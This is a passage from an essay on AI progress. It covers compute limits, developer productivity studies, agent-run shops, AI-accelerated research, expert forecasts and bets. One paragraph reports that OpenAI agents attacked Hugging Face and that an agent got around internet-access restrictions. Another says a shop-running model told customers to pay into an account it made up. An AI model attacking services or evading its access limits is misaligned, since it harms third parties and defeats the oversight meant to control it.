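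The same thing happens with money. If a leading training run cost $1 billion in 2026 and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $9 billion in 2028, $81 billion in 2030 and $729 billion in 2032. The 2030 figure is about equal to Levin and Maas's estimate for a year of Apollo-scale spending. Large companies could pay for the 2028 run, but the 2032 run would need either enormous revenue from AI or governments willing to spend on it as they would on a war. This is why estimates of when the current growth must end mostly fall between 2028 and 2032. Abram Demski thought the money for bigger models might run out around 2028, and 80,000 Hours puts the limits on chips, electricity and technical staff at about 2032.

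Reaching the limits would slow progress but not stop it. If the fourfold yearly growth in computation of early 2025 fell to 1.5-fold while better algorithms kept adding about threefold, effective computation would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of twelvefold. If scores on Epoch's index rise with the logarithm of effective computation, their yearly gain would fall from 14 points to about 8.5, and by Naam's rule METR's horizon would double every seven months, as it did before 2024. The slowdown might be worse, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

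METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, computation or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of such limits changed several times during its visit.

Long lead times also make some things easier to predict. Most of the advanced chips made in 2028 will come from factories that already exist or are under construction, so analysts can estimate the supply years ahead. This helps in forecasting AGI, but the same lead times weaken the six-month claim, because if AGI needs much more computation than those factories can supply, no amount of effort will remove that obstacle in six months.

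Developers also delayed their own work in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns also led the company to abandon the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody could have predicted any of these delays from a trend in test scores.

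## What AI systems achieve in real work and in AI research

Most of the tests used to track AI ability are more neatly defined than paid work. A programmer's change has to fit into a large system, satisfy the colleague who reviews it, and make sense to whoever maintains it two years later. Several teams have measured what happens when people use AI in their own jobs or give it a whole job to do. It is important to measure this in AI research too, because systems that sped up that research could help clear many of the remaining obstacles sooner.

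### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

One of the most careful experiments found that AI slowed programmers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to assign each task to be done with or without access to AI. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, padding the code or splitting one job into several could not make developers look more productive with AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

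The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The slowdown may not apply to many other people, because these developers knew their code very well, their projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Their mistake about their own speed matters more here than the slowdown, because much of the evidence on AI research consists of researchers' estimates of how much faster they work.

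METR, where Becker and colleagues worked, began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are therefore consistent with no effect.

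METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the experiment lost many of the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine that take two hours either way. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without it, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the experiment measures no saving. METR calls its new data very weak evidence about the size of the saving.

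### More code, but not much more software

A study of a whole company avoids some of these problems, though it can't assign AI at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes it has accepted.

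The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Without that subtraction, the estimate of AI's effect would have included anything else that sped up the whole company.

Output per developer rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with practice, roughly doubling after about nine months. Under strict controls for other changes at the company, the gain was about 50%. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting up their work. But this was a favourable case because the company did not limit its staff's use of commercial AI tools, and the gain hardly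 appeared in the older parts of its code.

By the end of the study, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as AI-written. If AI had done 90% of each developer's work, output could have risen as much as tenfold. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much faster people work.

Code review became a bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, but some weaknesses in code take longer than a few months to cause problems.

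*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes this burden, although 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI in the open-source code of 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, it found them in 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum estimate of AI use. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically eight percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappears when the analysis gives each contributor equal weight, so a few very active accounts may be responsible for it.

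The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed code through to finished products. It combined records of AI use with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The total gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, the study found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use.

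They explain the difference by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a standard formula with this elasticity and equal weights,

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the work done with AI, H is the human work it depends on, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of A would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the observed 30% rise in releases.

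Counts of releases and app downloads leave out software that people write for themselves or their employers, so the true gain may be larger. The gain may also grow as companies reorganise around the new tools, which the developers in the study by He and colleagues gradually learned to do.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

The studies of programmers looked at people working with AI, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do whole freelance projects on their own. The benchmark has 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the professionals' work took more than 6,000 hours and was worth more than $140,000. That averages at least 25 hours and $580 per project.

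Three human evaluators compare the AI agent's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, then vote. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this as a quality that a paying client would accept. Scale Labs, which helped create the test, reports 94.4% agreement between the evaluators.

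In October 2025, the best agent passed six projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set that record, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to The Decoder. Evaluators could test Fable 5 on only 218 projects before the American government restricted access to it. It passed about 35 of them, and would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed every untested project.

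The score rose sixfold in about eight months. At that rate it would pass 60% early in 2027, although the remaining projects are probably harder. The best agent still fails about five projects in six. The scoring gives no credit for partial success, so a nearly finished animation counts the same as an empty file, even though a freelancer could make good use of the animation.

Even a high score would not show that AI could replace the freelancers. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The agent doesn't have to find the client, work out what they really want, or cope when they change their mind.

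### Agents in charge of businesses and events

Running a business includes much of what these projects leave out. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, first built a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the simulation finished with about $840. But the models sometimes failed badly, for instance by misunderstanding when a delivery would arrive and never recovering.

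That spring, Andon Labs and Anthropic let a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People restocked the fridge, and the model did the rest. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15. Models had beaten a person in the simulation, but that had not prepared them for customers who kept asking for discounts.

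Later in 2025, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and costs mostly stopped losing money in the office shop, where customers were friendly. A similar machine faced a harder test at *The Wall Street Journal*, where journalists trying to break the system talked it into giving away its stock, including a games console. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Agents have had some success with public events. In June 2025 four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment by the group AI Digest, organised a story reading in a San Francisco park. They set the date and found an audience of twenty-three people, but they needed a human volunteer to run the event on the day.

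The AI-run shop and the Stockholm café that Wiblin described in July 2026 were also losing money. Many new businesses lose money at first, and nobody ran an identical café with a human manager for comparison, so the kinds of mistakes made in these trials are more informative than the losses. Some of those mistakes, such as repeating a bad pricing decision, would probably be rarer if models could learn continually.

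### Why free coding might only double the pace of research

AI research has messy parts too. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 50 go on coding and 50 on choosing the question, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. If AI made the coding instant, the project would still take 50 days, so better coding alone could at most double the speed of the research.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

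1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast.

| Share of the work that is coding | Overall pace if coding is 8 times as fast | Overall pace if coding is free |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 4.7 times | 10 times |

If coding is half the work, speeding it up eightfold saves almost as much time as making it instantaneous. To save much more time, a laboratory has to speed up the other half.

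METR (2026) reached a higher estimate from Anthropic's published figures. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, METR found that researchers had become more than twice as productive under every economic model it tried. In one common model, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

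The two calculations differ because Amdahl's law keeps the amount of code per project fixed. On that assumption, even if coding took no time, the amount of code would only have doubled. An eightfold rise must mean that researchers write more code for each project, that the rest of their work has also sped up, or that the code has become longer or less useful. If the extra code runs more experiments or builds better tools, METR's answer may be close to right. But on GitHub, 2.8 times as many commits produced only 1.3 times as many releases, so it is risky to assume that the extra code is as useful as the old.

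### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about themselves

In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It described the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

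OpenAI therefore met its deadline, but by its own definition and measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, since interns also need help, but a researcher who has to check on an agent several times a day saves much less time than one who can leave it alone for days. The target for March 2028 is much more demanding, because an automated researcher would have to choose good questions as well as carry out the work.

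*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this. If the models give Claude too much credit, the 26% is too high, but the rise is real as long as that bias stayed about the same.

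If the 26% of the work that Claude now leads took no human time and nothing else changed, research would go at most 35% faster, by Amdahl's law. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise that work, or larger, because Claude also helps with the rest.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. That is fairly consistent with METR's uncertain estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, which had lasted less than a year. METR thinks most of that speed-up came from using AI in research, which is stronger evidence that AI is already helping to build its successors than any count of lines of code.

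Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 estimated a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. The developers in METR's first experiment believed they had saved a fifth of their time when they had lost a fifth, so neither estimate is reliable on its own.

### Two research papers that the experts rejected

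Outsiders have begun to test directly how well AI agents do AI research. In most tests, an agent tries to improve a set metric, such as how fast a small model trains, and agents have become very good at this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents can also answer a question without a fixed target.

The main questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so the agents could not find the answers online. One question was how the personalities that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it learned on. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' results.

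Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips for experiments and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

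The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the original authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly, and settled for weak negative results. In the personality study, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its method after 5.

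The agents also made little use of feedback. The AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and over about fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by qualifying their claims instead of starting again with a better design. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

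Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, in case the first set-up had held the agents back. This agent made most of the same mistakes as the earlier agents. It found a better set of real data, but used up its budget in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some core team members were also known, as they acknowledge, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team released the reviews so that others can check them, along with the agents' logs for the study that was already public. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the main finding, that the agents could carry out a plan well but were bad at noticing when it was wrong, fits what happened in the businesses.

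That weakness might matter less inside a company, where an experienced researcher can spot a bad plan after an hour and redirect the agent. Much of AI development may also consist of improving scores on fixed metrics. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it depends on open-ended research, which affects whether a large speed-up requires better judgement.

### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

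If AI speeds up AI research, each model helps to build a better one, which helps even more with the next. In principle, progress could then keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and works out how strong the feedback would have to be to produce it.

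They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. From past models, they estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency (getting the same result with less computation) adds about 0.065 points. They also assume that a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves efficiency by 1%, since both have roughly tripled each year. Suppose a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by 15%. Efficiency then eventually improves by 15% too, which adds 15 × 0.065, or about one more point. Each one-point gain leads to another, and the loop sustains itself. If research effort rises by less than 15%, each gain is smaller than the last.

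Their rough estimate for recent models is a 9% gain in engineers' productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If engineers are now four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported of Mythos Preview, the gain works out to about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. At 9%, the loop adds to progress but eventually fades, because each gain is smaller than the last. One extra point leads to a further gain of a little under 0.6 points, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first.

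Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true number may be well below 9%. But they think the value of each point is rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they list puts algorithmic improvement at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so even 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises again. The overall estimate suggests that the loop is probably still too weak, but better data could change that.

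Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop as it grows. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work besides final training runs, so agents with thousands of new ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. By Amdahl's law, if AI improves one part of training and people have to improve another, the part that improves more slowly soon accounts for most of the cost.

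Even a lasting doubling of research speed would only partly support the six-month claim. The solved problems typically took about a year, counting from the latest reasonable starting dates, or about two years, counting from the earliest. Doubling the speed would cut these times to six months and a year. The time needed to clear obstacles that depend on building chip factories or testing cars on the road would fall much less.

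The loop might also clear the wrong obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most jobs need. Agents could keep speeding up training without producing a model that learns on the job or has good judgement. Narrow progress could still lead to broad abilities, for example if an agent trying to raise a test score discovered a method that lets models learn from much less data. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, but they expect narrow abilities to accelerate first.

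## How forecasts, expert surveys and bets have turned out

Estimates of how quickly AI can speed up its own development are still mostly forecasts. People have been forecasting AI for about seventy years, long enough to check how accurate their forecasts have been.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the first large study of AI predictions in 2012. They used 257 predictions that volunteers had collected, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the 95 put it 15 to 25 years away. The predictions that were still open looked much like the ones that had already failed, and experts' predictions differed little from those of non-experts.

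The finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, noticed that the data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached their prediction, and treated the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts' predictions. As a result, some people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In AI Impacts' cleaned-up data, people who worked specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. They may know more about it, but people who think AGI is a century away are also less likely to work on it.

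Public predictions have a similar problem, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to speak up. When Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, the median estimate for human-level AI was 50 years, much longer than Simon or Minsky had predicted. ChatGPT was released 50 years later, in 2022, but AGI had not arrived. Muehlhauser found that optimism peaked between 1956 and about 1973, and that people have since exaggerated how strong it was. The famous failed predictions come largely from a few people in that one period, so they are weak evidence of what most experts believed even then.

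### What AI researchers say when asked

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). The median date they gave for a 50% chance of this was between 2040 and 2050.

AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third, which had 2,778 respondents and used nearly the same questions as the rounds before it. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580.

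The surveys use two versions of the AGI question. Some respondents give dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others give dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year by which the combined answers give each milestone a 50% chance.

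| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest round, the answers in these two columns were 56 years apart, though they should be close together. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that any occupation could be considered one complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. In defining full automation, AI Impacts also tells people to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. And it assigns the two versions at random, so the groups should hold similar views. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "task" makes people picture something short and well defined, while "occupation" reminds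 them of everything a surgeon or a head teacher does in a week.

Asking for a year instead of a probability has a smaller effect on forecasts. Some respondents give the year in which the chance of AGI will reach 50%, and others say how likely AGI is within a given number of years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

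The method of combining answers also affects a survey's result. AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 30%. The average is 55%, so the combined median falls before 2040, even though two of the three put the chance below 50%.

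Only about 10% of those invited responded, and people at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. Their absence could make the survey's dates too late if insiders know something others don't, or more accurate if working there makes people overconfident. The trend is harder to dismiss, since researchers have given earlier and earlier dates in answer to nearly identical questions. The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, so these researchers have not always said that AGI is twenty years away.

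Most AI researchers never accepted Conjecture's timeline, but they didn't rule it out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines beating people at every task by 2027.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have the best records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers answers from April and May 2026. It used a strict definition of AGI, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the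 median superforecaster in 2047.

Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so their overall median date would be later than 2050.

The panel's survey results are also easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any software engineer and compress years of research into weeks. A reader objected that the question had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best description of what had happened. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could then answer 23% because they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

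### Test scores that arrived early

The institute also asked participants in a 2022 tournament whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) collects more recent cases. Several are forecasts by Benjamin Todd himself, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who joined the institute's panel in August 2025. He expected faster progress than most of the panel, so most of them underestimated it by more than he did.

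| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
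| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The 94% score on FrontierMath is slightly inflated because Epoch repaired or removed many faulty problems in June 2026. But models had passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 a year early, before these changes.

Forecasters were further off on unsolved mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the institute's panel was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd thinks it is probably right, although formal confirmation could take several years. He had put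 the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

He gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one, and the new rate continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. When scores are low, a jump from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will see the first jump and expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%, not 20%.

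Some forecasts have matched the pace of AI progress. At the start of 2025, AI Digest surveyed people who expected human-level AI by about 2030, most of whom follow AI closely. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks. On one of these, RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, the best AI score at the end of 2024 was 0.61. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, and experts at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. The forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance in 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) found in May that AI had already passed the median expert.

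The same group badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow about two and a half times, to $16 billion, but it grew almost fivefold, to $30 billion. They also overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

### Metaculus moved later, then partly back

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits them, has a long-running question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. At the start of 2025, the combined forecast was July 2031. By January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, it had moved 28 months later, to November 2033.

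Much of that change came from the discovery that training on mathematics and code did not carry over well to messier work. Forecasters also paid more attention to the old problem that improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. A company might therefore need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its previous pace. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid progress, left this slowdown out of its first model, and adding it moved the forecast dates back by one to two years.

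Opinion then reversed within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI both released much better coding models on the same day in early February 2026, and each company said its model had helped to develop itself. Programmers were already enthusiastic about Claude Code. 80,000 Hours suspected that opinion had swung too far in both directions, and that AI might have become useful enough for ordinary workplaces without any change in how fast it was improving. By 26 July, the forecast in Metaculus's list of questions was October 2032, so forecasters had undone a little under half of the delay.

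The forecast time until AGI barely changed overall. It was six and a half years at the start of 2025, almost eight a year later, and six and a quarter in July 2026. A group that had learnt nothing about AGI in those 18 months should have kept the same forecast date, which would have shortened the wait by a year and a half.

The question also requires more than most current definitions of AGI. The system must pass a long Turing test and several written benchmarks, and it must be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so some of the remaining wait may be for advances in robotics.

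### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company in early 2027, then the rest of AI research, and superhuman AI follows within the year. The scenario describes one likely future, and its authors' median dates were later. According to 80,000 Hours, they expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story.

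In February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, developments that take ten months in the scenario would take about fifteen. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they then expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and Todd gives a range of 70 to 90%. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. It would arrive in March 2028 at 65% of the forecast pace, or in November 2027 at 75%.

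A scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction was therefore too fast by roughly a third, which is a good result for such a detailed forecast. It was too slow on revenue, as it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. But most of the scenario's important claims concern 2027, and those could still be wrong even if it was nearly right about the build-up.

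In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be AGI by most definitions, and the end of 2027 is slightly earlier than Conjecture's deadline.

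The main reason was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. In their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group.

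Lifland and colleagues' model gave a 4% chance to the result that METR estimated, and they mostly attributed the mismatch to errors in the model rather than in METR's measurement. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in these the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Because they had thought such futures very unlikely three months before, this date deserves less weight than their simpler extrapolations, which run from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

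The measurement could also be off. METR's range for the whole speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI's share of it would be only about 1.2 times. One sceptic of rapid self-improvement wrote that Anthropic's redactions left too much out of the report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is alarmed by the findings, said that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. It was reasonable to shorten timelines after such a report, but moving from after 2028 to 2027 is a large change to base on one largely unpublished measurement.

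### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The six months ended that September.

If he meant all code, he was wrong, because most programmers were still writing much of their own. In October 2025 he defended a narrower version of the forecast, saying it had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, went further and said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer.

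Anthropic's later figures make this hard to accept for the company as a whole. Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes a figure of more than 90% for November. By this measure, the share probably passed 90% between 14 and 20 months after Amodei spoke, even though Anthropic was the company where the forecast was most likely to come true. Cherny may have been counting differently or thinking mainly of his own team.

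The percentage also doesn't show how much human work AI has replaced. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day, as she always has, and an AI adds 900 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would have written otherwise, AI is writing 90% of the code but has replaced none of her work.

Amodei made a related forecast at Davos in January 2026, that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. This forecast will be even harder to grade, because nobody has agreed on what counts as most of software engineering.

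### Bets

A bet requires both sides to agree beforehand on what would decide it. In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser on AGI readiness, bet Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above about 91%.

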